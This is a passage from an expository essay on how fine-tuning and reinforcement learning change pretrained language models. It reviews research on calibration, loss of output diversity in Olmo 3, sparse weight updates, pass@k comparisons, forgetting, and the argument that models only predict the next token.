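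Li and colleagues call these stretches "anchor spans" and suggest that they serve as a blueprint for a long answer. If so, the model's internal vectors might carry more information about later tokens. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's vectors, to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate on the RLHF version of Llama 2 7B than on the base version when each version was continuing its own text.

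The probe's better performance on the RLHF model is weak evidence of planning, because that model's text is more predictable and a probe should do better on it whether or not the model plans. Li and colleagues give the same explanation. The rhyme experiments on Claude intervened on the model, but a probe only reads information from it and can't show that the model uses that information. Vectors from the base model predicted the RLHF model's tokens better than the RLHF model's vectors predicted the base model's tokens, which fits the idea that RLHF selects from what the base model could already write.

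Li and colleagues also argue that a model of fixed capacity cannot avoid some trade-off between predicting text and acting. A model that writes towards a goal does better when it can predict what it will write later, so it should reduce its uncertainty about that text, whereas a model of all text has to preserve the uncertainty in the text it models.

The two demands conflict only if they apply in the same context. A language model gives separate probabilities for each context, so it could concentrate probability on a few answers when responding to a user and spread it widely when continuing a news story. The RLHF models partly did this. They spread probability widely on text written by people, but predicted that text less accurately than the base models did. The experiments therefore show a trade-off in these models, but not that every fine-tuned model must have one.

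### Predicting what people will do

The comparison between Leela and Maia showed that a chess network that plays well predicts an average player's moves poorly. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

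In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. The researchers gave each model the rules and the dialogue so far, stopped the prompt where the person's decision would go, and read off the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual choices. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions, and pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3.

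They also ran the test on choices between lotteries and on matrix games, in which two players each choose between two options and a table gives the payoff for every combination.

| Decisions predicted | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games played for ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
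| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four multi-round games, base models won 213 comparisons and tuned models won 22. Tuned models won by about 4.1 to 1 on matrix games that people played only once, and by 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

Base models kept their advantage when both kinds of model received the same prompt format. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, while tuned models received the markers that divide a conversation into turns, a difference that could have explained the result. When both received plain text, base models still won 5.0 to 1. When both received the conversation markers, which the base models had not trained on, base models won 5.3 to 1. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the tuned models either, and base models won that version 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

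Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training rewards. People who rate answers tend to approve of fair and cooperative behaviour, so tuning shifts a model's predictions towards that behaviour. Those predictions are poor in long games, where people bluff and retaliate. People stay closer to the textbook answer when they make a single simple decision. To check this, the researchers compared choices and predictions in the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

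The reversal is also evidence that tuning doesn't simply damage a model, because general damage should have made the tuned versions worse at everything.

Base models may simply be better at continuing the record of a game, which could also explain much of this evidence without a better theory of human motives. Tuned models did better in the first round of bargaining (61 wins to 32), negotiation and persuasion, but base models did better from the second round onwards, with 82 wins to 4 in bargaining. From the second round, the prompt contains a record of the game so far, often including the person's earlier decisions, and a base model is trained to continue whatever pattern a document contains. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from modelling the opponent, from using the history or from the novelty of the situations.

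The win counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because pairs from the same developer share data and methods and so aren't fully independent. The Qwen family alone supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons in the long games. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, and not all the differences were small. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion weights and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

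### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. About 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Correlation with people's choices doesn't measure calibration, because halving all of a model's probabilities would leave the correlation unchanged.

Next-token training favours calibration for a reason that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose that a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on each of many questions but is right on only 70% of them. Multiply the probability of every preferred answer by the same factor *s*, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average cross-entropy becomes, apart from a constant,

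−0.7 ln *s* + ln(1 + 0.9(*s* − 1)).

The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so making *s* smaller reduces the loss. The minimum is at *s* = 0.26, where the preferred answers have a probability of 0.7 and the loss is 0.15 lower than at *s* = 1. In general, the slope at *s* = 1 is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Training can therefore easily improve a model that is overconfident in this way, without teaching it which answers are wrong.

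The argument covers only broad errors in confidence. If a model gave every answer a probability of 0.7 and 70% of its answers were correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else provides no such correction. As in the "pie" and "tart" example, the best policy under this reward always gives the most likely answer, and a KL penalty only moderates this tendency.

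OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training changes the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, the average gap between the two was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage or data caused the change. The model is also now several generations old.

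Similar evidence on other models is also fairly old. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration got worse during tuning. The theory gives good reason to expect overconfidence after training on rewards, but we can't tell from the GPT-4 figures how large the effect is in current systems. A developer could also counteract the effect, for example by rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately.

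### Variety at each stage of training

If a model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations, its repeated answers to the same prompt should become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how alike the answers were across the stages of Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions, each with about 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

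Their main measure of variety uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, which is 0 when all the vectors are the same. For the Think models, the researchers removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The base model's average score was 0.32. The table gives the changes as percentages of that score.

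| Line of models | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both the Think and Instruct lines. Earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages, including DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning, and the Olmo results suggest one reason for the disagreement. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had little left by then.

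The figure of −38 for Instruct is the change from the original base model. But Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after its SFT, when variety had already fallen by 62%. The further SFT therefore made the answers more varied, recovering part of that loss.

The models' wording became more varied even where their answers became more similar in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who reads a few stories may notice the fresh phrasing and miss the recurring plots. Think's variety of meaning fell even more, by 78%, on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, on which people legitimately disagree.

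Some of these losses came with clear improvements. A language model judge chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's at least 97% of the time, but chose the RL-Zero models' stories only about half the time.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that RL would preserve variety if it took a base model all the way to Think's level, because the RL-Zero models changed little on other measures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right on its first attempt, the six RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, and Think got 93%. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy will probably preserve the variety of its answers too.

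One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, is a partial exception. Its success rate on the programming test HumanEval was 66.5%, up from the base model's 1.6%, and its answers there did not become less varied. But on another programming test, MBPP, the success rate rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so much of the HumanEval gain may come from learning what form of answer the test accepts.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the narrowing

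Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' written reasoning makes their answers similar. They supplied an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer directly. They report that this never restored variety and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

Their results for most tasks support this conclusion. On GSM8K, the final Think model scored 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, far below the base model's 0.172. But the summarisation results don't fit. On summaries of Reddit posts, the Think model scored 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without, close to the base model's 0.353. Its score was also higher without reasoning on two sets of news articles, and more than twice as high on one of them.

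Skipping the reasoning also made the summaries worse. The judge preferred Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% of the time without it, so much of the additional variety may consist of bad summaries. Still, skipping the reasoning changed how varied the answers were on these tasks, so the format contributes to the narrowing in some cases.

### How much of the lost variety was error

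When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, but that loss of variety isn't a drawback. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among all answers and among only the correct ones, on tasks where answers can be checked. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the removal of errors can't fully explain the narrowing.

They report that removing wrong answers explains about 17% of the lost variety on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a required format. They report 36% to 43% on mathematics and more than 90% on HumanEval. They also report 62% on MBPP, but the diversity scores they list for the final Think and Instruct models give 35% to 38%.

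The share for HumanEval is also uncertain because measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and the base model rarely solved these problems. Those it solved twice were probably the easiest, and easy programming problems tend to have fewer sensible solutions. The base model's correct answers may therefore look less varied than they would over the whole test, which would make the genuine narrowing look smaller.

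Variety among correct answers is useful for a common way of improving accuracy, which is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. Doing this with 16 answers per GSM8K problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, and its 16 answers were so similar that the extra ones added little.

It is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 percentage points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

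### Separating the loss from the data

These results show that whether a training stage uses next-token prediction or RL is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. SFT minimises the same loss formula as pretraining, yet in Olmo 3 it removed far more variety than any later stage. The drop in variety came from successful training, because a model that learns to match narrow text produces narrow text too.

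Suppose that when a base model is asked for a story, it sets the story in a city, in a forest, at sea or on a farm, each with a probability of 0.25. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, or 1.39 here. If 85% of the stories in the SFT data take place in a forest and 5% in each of the other settings, a model that learns perfectly from the data will reproduce those proportions, and its entropy will fall to 0.59. This would happen even if the developer wanted the examples to teach only good prose.

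The data for the Think models were similarly narrow. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning and answers came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct stage drew on several sources, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why it restored some variety. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because the two stages also started from different weights and only the Think examples included written reasoning. They leave a direct test of the data to future work.

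They also suggest that the data determine when variety is lost, not how much remains, because Think and Instruct finished with similar levels of variety. This is weak evidence for a general limit because it comes from only two lines of models, which share their first SFT stage.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, come closer to isolating the effect of the data. They ran SFT themselves, so the loss formula stayed the same and no preference training or RL followed. To measure variety, they had a language model label stories by features such as setting, genre and the main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels. The more closely a model fitted the SFT data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more SFT examples reduced the variety further. One would expect both results if the model is copying a narrow distribution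 with increasing accuracy.

The same mechanism could explain why, among the commercial Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, while larger base models wrote more varied ones. Springer and colleagues attribute this to larger models fitting the tuning data more closely. But the official tuned models had also been through other kinds of post-training, so only the researchers' own training runs isolate the effect of SFT. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, made their stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'.

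The result of fine-tuning depends on both the data and which tokens the developer counts in the loss. Springer and colleagues chose these tokens to keep the benefits of SFT without narrowing the variety of answers. They pretrained models on documents that each began with a short list of topics, entities and other features. During SFT, each example contained a prompt, a similar list and an answer, but the loss covered only the answer. SFT therefore taught the model to write a good answer about a given topic but didn't directly train it to choose topics. To generate text, the model first writes a list and then an answer based on it.

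A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary SFT model and a base model. Leaving the list out of the loss changes the objective only slightly, but the lists also changed the pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Most comparisons between a base model and a tuned one are hard to interpret because the training examples change along with the objective. This was true of Li and colleagues' RLHF models and of the tuned models in the games that Shapira and colleagues studied. Olmo's RL-Zero and Think models started from the same base weights, but RL-Zero learned from its own answers and Think from two teachers' answers. To measure the effect of the loss, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model on the same set of answers, using the next-token loss for one copy and a reward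 for the other. The rejection sampling experiments in *DeepSeekMath* came fairly close, but the two methods scored the answers differently.

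## How much of the pretrained model survives fine-tuning

Differences in output don't show whether fine-tuning built something new inside the network or made better use of what pretraining had put there. A model that solves twice as many problems after fine-tuning may have learned new methods, or it may already have had them and used them unreliably. To find out which, researchers have studied the network's internals, by tracing computations and comparing weights, and its outputs, by giving base models many attempts at problems that their fine-tuned versions solve.

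### One computation before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared how four versions of one model keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on), then ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% of these prompts right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, got 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, a different task, got 82%.

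The researchers used path patching to find the parts of Llama-7B that do this task. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one with other boxes and objects. Then they repeated the normal run but replaced the signal between two components with the one from the scrambled run. If the probability of "apple" fell sharply, that connection mattered. They worked backwards from the output, then pruned, and arrived at a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups.

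The circuit works mainly by position. Some heads find the correct object's position in the prompt, others pass that position on, and the last group attends to it and copies the object. In one test, the researchers took the position signals from a prompt with a question about its third box and inserted them into a prompt with a question about its first. The model then tended to answer with the third object in the prompt that received the signals.

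Prakash and colleagues then disabled every attention head outside the 72-head circuit by fixing its output at an average value. With only the circuit active, Llama-7B scored 66%, Vicuna 65%, and the two arithmetic models 73% and 72%, while random sets of heads scored about zero. The circuit from pretraining was therefore still present after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models it scored higher alone than the whole base model did.

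The original circuit accounted for only 88% to 89% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. A new search in those models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original groups, so Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. That seems right about the method the models use. But fine-tuning also more than doubled the size of the circuit, and whether to call the result a new mechanism is partly a matter of taste.

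In a last experiment, they copied the outputs of heads in the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the final group raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. The base model could use these signals, so fine-tuning must have kept the way the network encodes them. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the improvement began, because the final group's output already contains the answer and reflects every improvement earlier in the network.

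The study covers one task, which the base model could already do two-thirds of the time, and arithmetic training put little pressure on the network to develop a different method. Prakash and colleagues say that researchers will need to test more tasks and models to establish whether the pattern is typical.

### How many weights change

A cruder approach is to count the weights that differ after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for published models, treating a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. After RL (which here includes preference methods such as DPO), 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

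They also repeated two RL runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better on the test questions than those from the first runs, and no weight differed by more than 0.0001 between the two versions of a model. Evidently, the weights that had seemed not to change could be left out of training.

How many weights fine-tuning leaves unchanged appears to depend mainly on who wrote the training text. SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7%. The data mattered more than the training stage, as it did for variety in the Olmo models. The KL penalty made little difference, since GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

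Counts of changed weights need correcting because the storage format can hide small updates. Most current models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest change the format can register at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by one millionth in the same direction, that takes about 2,000 steps, and the steps add up only if the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight.

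A fixed cutoff also ignores how large a change is relative to the weight. For example, a weight that falls from 0.0001 to 0.000092 has lost 8% of its value but counts as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cutoff relative to each weight's size and found that RL left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of ProRL, a small model with an unusually long RL run that changed most of its stored weights.

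When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes every step larger, most of the unchanged weights in their RL runs began to change too. They also cite an experiment in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the effect but didn't improve the model's performance. RL therefore acts on most of the network, but it moves many weights by amounts too small for the storage format to record. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) adds that plain gradient descent leaves even more weights unchanged than AdamW, a widely used update rule, probably because AdamW enlarges the smallest steps. The number of unchanged weights thus depends on the training software as well as on what the model learned.

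After these corrections, the locations of the larger changes still show a pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL versions of one 1.5-billion-weight model, trained on different data with different algorithms. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two versions had changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. This excess overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. The pretrained weights therefore help determine where RL makes its visible changes.

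### Why the pretrained model steers the changes

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that covers both RL and SFT. For each weight θᵢ they measure the Fisher information, which is how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight:

*Fᵢ* = E[(∂ ln π(*y*)/∂θᵢ)²]

Many weights score low because they affect all the likely next tokens in the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally doesn't change their relative probabilities, since softmax depends only on differences between logits.

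The expected update for a weight is an average of this sensitivity multiplied by a training signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this update is at most *S*√*Fᵢ*, where *S* depends on the objective but is the same for every weight. Any objective with a moderate *S* therefore makes only a small update to a weight that has little influence on the model's answers.

The formula for *S* also suggests why SFT changes so much more. With a reward of 0 or 1, *S* can't exceed 0.5. In SFT, *S* measures the mismatch between the example answers and the model's own. If a prompt has only one example answer, and the model would give that answer once in a thousand attempts, *S* is √999, or about 32. If the model would give it half the time, *S* is 1.

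Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a base model with 1.7 billion weights and a mathematics reward. Before RL, they selected the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information and froze the rest. Training only the selected weights achieved 85% of the improvement of full training, and selecting 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. The selection never used the reward, so the pretrained model alone was enough to identify weights on which RL could work well. However, other sets may also work, and the inequality limits a single step rather than a whole training run.

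None of these counts measures how much a model's behaviour has changed. A token's score is the sum of thousands of products, each a weight multiplied by an entry in the final vector, so small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the vector has 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1, and the right token has a probability of 0.2 while a wrong one has 0.8. Changing each of the right token's 4,096 weights by 0.0005, in whichever direction raises its score, adds 2.05 to the score. Softmax then multiplies the token's odds by 7.8, which raises its probability to 0.66. Generation magnifies the effect, because a different first token gives every later step a different text to continue.

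### Stretching and turning

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares whole matrices instead of single weights. Singular value decomposition separates a matrix's effect on a vector into three steps. The matrix splits the vector into components along one set of perpendicular axes, stretches or shrinks each component by its own factor, and places the results along a second set of perpendicular axes.

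He and Cao applied this to a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two fine-tuned versions, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on long written reasoning from a stronger model. In both versions, fine-tuning had multiplied the main stretch factors by nearly the same number throughout the network and had turned each matrix's two sets of axes by nearly the same rotation.

They checked this by replacing the instruction-tuned model's stretch factors with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems went from 85.1% to 85.6%. Using stretch factors from a different pretrained model with the same architecture reduced accuracy to zero. Undoing the rotation on one side of the attention matrices also reduced it to zero, and applying the other side's rotation there brought it back to 84.5%.

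He and Cao take these results to mean that post-training only turns the axes that pretraining laid down, so that pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can do. The matching rotations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a small change to a matrix with closely spaced stretch factors tends to produce them whether or not the change comes from learning. For example, changing the top right entry of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the stretch factors, which become 1.002 and 0.988, but turns the two sets of axes by 22.4° and 22.6°. The swaps do show that the fine-tuned matrices stay close to the pretrained ones, but the example with 4,096 weights illustrates that closeness in weights does not tightly limit how much behaviour can change.

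Zhu and colleagues report that SFT distorts the stretch factors while RL preserves them, but He and Cao report nearly uniform scaling after both SFT and RL.

### Many attempts at the same problem

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a large gain from RL alone. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT and trained a base model by rewarding correct answers, without showing it worked solutions during this stage. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, the company says that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the model's weights were unchanged at the end.

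An average over single attempts can't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve before. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

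Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. RL raises the chance to 90% on seven of them and reduces it to zero on the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The RL model is far better for a user who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems if someone samples 256 answers and can recognise the right one.

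Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They tested several model families on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but on the mathematics tests the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They also report that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote. They conclude that current RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

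Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the results on code support the same conclusion, and passing a full set of program tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

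The Olmo models show a similar pattern on easier problems. Karouzos and colleagues report that all 13 versions, from the base model to the final Think model, solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts. Think's much higher accuracy on a single attempt therefore came mainly from greater reliability.

### When a rare solution counts as a new one

A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a trivial sense the base model already contains every solution. Pass@*k* is a more practical test because it checks whether the model produces a correct solution within *k* attempts, and the result depends on *k*.

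Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model chooses the right step one time in ten. It will write the whole solution once in 10 billion attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model will write the solution 35% of the time. One could call this selection, since the base model could already produce every step, or a new ability, since no one could have got the whole solution out of the base model. Training on the final answer to this problem alone wouldn't produce the improvement, because the model would never produce a correct attempt to reward. Training first on easier problems that use some of the same steps might.

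RL could therefore do more than Yue and colleagues observed, and Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that it did with their method, ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, and found tasks that it could solve but the starting model could not, no matter how many attempts it had. However, the starting model had already been through SFT on another model's reasoning, so the comparison is between two stages of fine-tuning.

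In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of unrewarded attempts. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all. From these they chose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, had a stronger model write structured solutions, and used the solutions for a brief round of SFT. They then applied ordinary GRPO, and ran the whole cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

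That does extend what the models could do, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that SFT on a stronger model's solutions can extend a model's range where RLVR does not. The half-point drop under ordinary RLVR supports their finding. At least three of the five "base" models in the comparison had also been fine-tuned before the experiment began.

RL can also settle on a bad method if the starting model leans that way. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a tiny example in which the prompt is 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the model adds two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but it also accepts "2, 2" after prompt 1. Suppose the model ignores the prompt and writes each digit as a 1 with probability *q*. Its average reward is then

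*q*² + 0.5(1 − *q*)²,

which is lowest at *q* = 1/3. If *q* starts above 1/3, small improvements lead to "1, 1" and a reward of 1. If it starts below, they lead to "2, 2" and a reward of 0.5, and training gets stuck there, because changing only one of the digits would earn nothing. The architecture, the reward and the algorithm are the same in both cases. Only the probabilities left by earlier training differ.

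In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to get a base model to reason well without changing its weights. They identified recurring kinds of reasoning step in fine-tuned models and found directions in the base model's internal vectors that induced the same steps. Adding these directions at suitable moments, at only about 12% of tokens, closed up to 91% of the gap to the fine-tuned models on mathematics tests. They interpret this as evidence that the base model can already carry out the reasoning steps and that fine-tuning teaches it when to use them. However, the fine-tuned models supplied the timing, and deciding when to check a result or change approach is a large part of solving a long problem.

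On the mathematics and code tasks used in these comparisons, ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make the model more reliably produce solutions it could already reach. There is less evidence about very long training runs and about tasks that are rare in pretraining data, where one would expect new solutions to appear.

### Traces of the pretraining objective

Pretraining can leave weaknesses as well as abilities. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted from the pretraining objective that a language model should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The same rule works for any sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it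 was an unlikely one.

A model that combines uncertain decoding with its expectations about text would make this kind of error. Suppose its reading of the letters favours the right word over a wrong one by 3 to 1, but the wrong word is ten times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 10, so the model writes the right word 23% of the time. Combining the two helps on most prompts, because the more likely word is usually the one the writer meant.

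GPT-4 had been through RLHF, so fine-tuning hadn't removed the effect. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. The different objective had weakened the effect but hadn't removed it. Neither study measured how strong the effect is in current models, which reason for much longer.

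### Forgetting and the order of stages

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a network's earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Many tasks depend on the same weights, and a loss computed on new data doesn't measure performance on old tasks. One remedy is to mix in old data, as in InstructGPT's training.

RL tends to forget less than SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because it changes fewer weights, but the rounding results make that explanation doubtful. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a better one in *RL's Razor*. They found that forgetting follows how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

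A small example shows why RL changes a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 10% of the time, correctly in style B 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If every SFT example is in style B, a model that learns perfectly from them writes only B, at a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. RL that rewards any correct answer can keep the original ratio of ten As to one B, at a divergence of ln(1/0.11), or 2.2. Both models now always answer correctly, but the RL model's divergence is less than half as large. When there are many ways to answer correctly, a model that learns from its own samples tends to end up at one close to where it began.

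If this is correct, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples are close to the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a toy problem where they could work out which set of correct answers was closest to the model's own. SFT on that set caused even less forgetting than RL did. So RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on, and the reward formula matters mainly because it leads the model to produce those answers itself.

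He and Cao suggest that forgetting happens when training upsets the match between a matrix's input and output axes. Their one-sided swap reduced accuracy to zero, which shows that a complete mismatch destroys performance. Ordinary forgetting is much milder, so the test does little to explain how a model loses one skill and keeps the rest.

Fine-tuning that causes less forgetting still causes some. The RLHF versions of Llama 2 got worse at predicting ordinary text, and in Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models could solve some problems that their RL versions could not.

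This helps explain why SFT usually comes before RL. SFT on answers from people or other models can change a model substantially, and it can introduce solutions that the model would almost never have sampled. RL can reward a solution only if the model sometimes samples it. If RL came first, it would have fewer solutions to reward, and later SFT on unfamiliar answers could undo some of its effects.

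### Base models that have already read chatbots

Anyone who compares a base model with a fine-tuned one assumes that the base model shows what pretraining on ordinary text produces. That was a fair assumption for GPT-2. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the web has filled with chatbot conversations and other chatbot-written text, so models trained on web pages now learn to predict these too. Some developers also add instructions and worked reasoning on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining.

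Yue and colleagues noticed that their base models' correct answers to the hardest AIME problems were often long and went back over their own steps, much like the output of a model trained to reason. The base models may have learned this from people's writing, or from pretraining data that included reasoning written by an earlier fine-tuned model. In the second case, RL may have produced the behaviour in the earlier model, and next-token prediction then passed it on to the base model. Researchers who tested the base model and found the ability there would credit it to pretraining, even if it first came from RL.

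## The claim that language models only predict the next token

Many people dismiss talk of reasoning in language models on the ground that the models "only predict the next token". Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token.
2. Its developers trained it to predict the next token.
3. A system trained only to do one thing does only that thing.
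4. Therefore, a language model does not reason or understand.

The general rule in step 3 has some everyday support. A spam filter trained on labelled emails only sorts emails. Training changes a network's weights only in ways that lower the loss, so one might expect the network to learn only what lowers the loss.

### Who makes the argument

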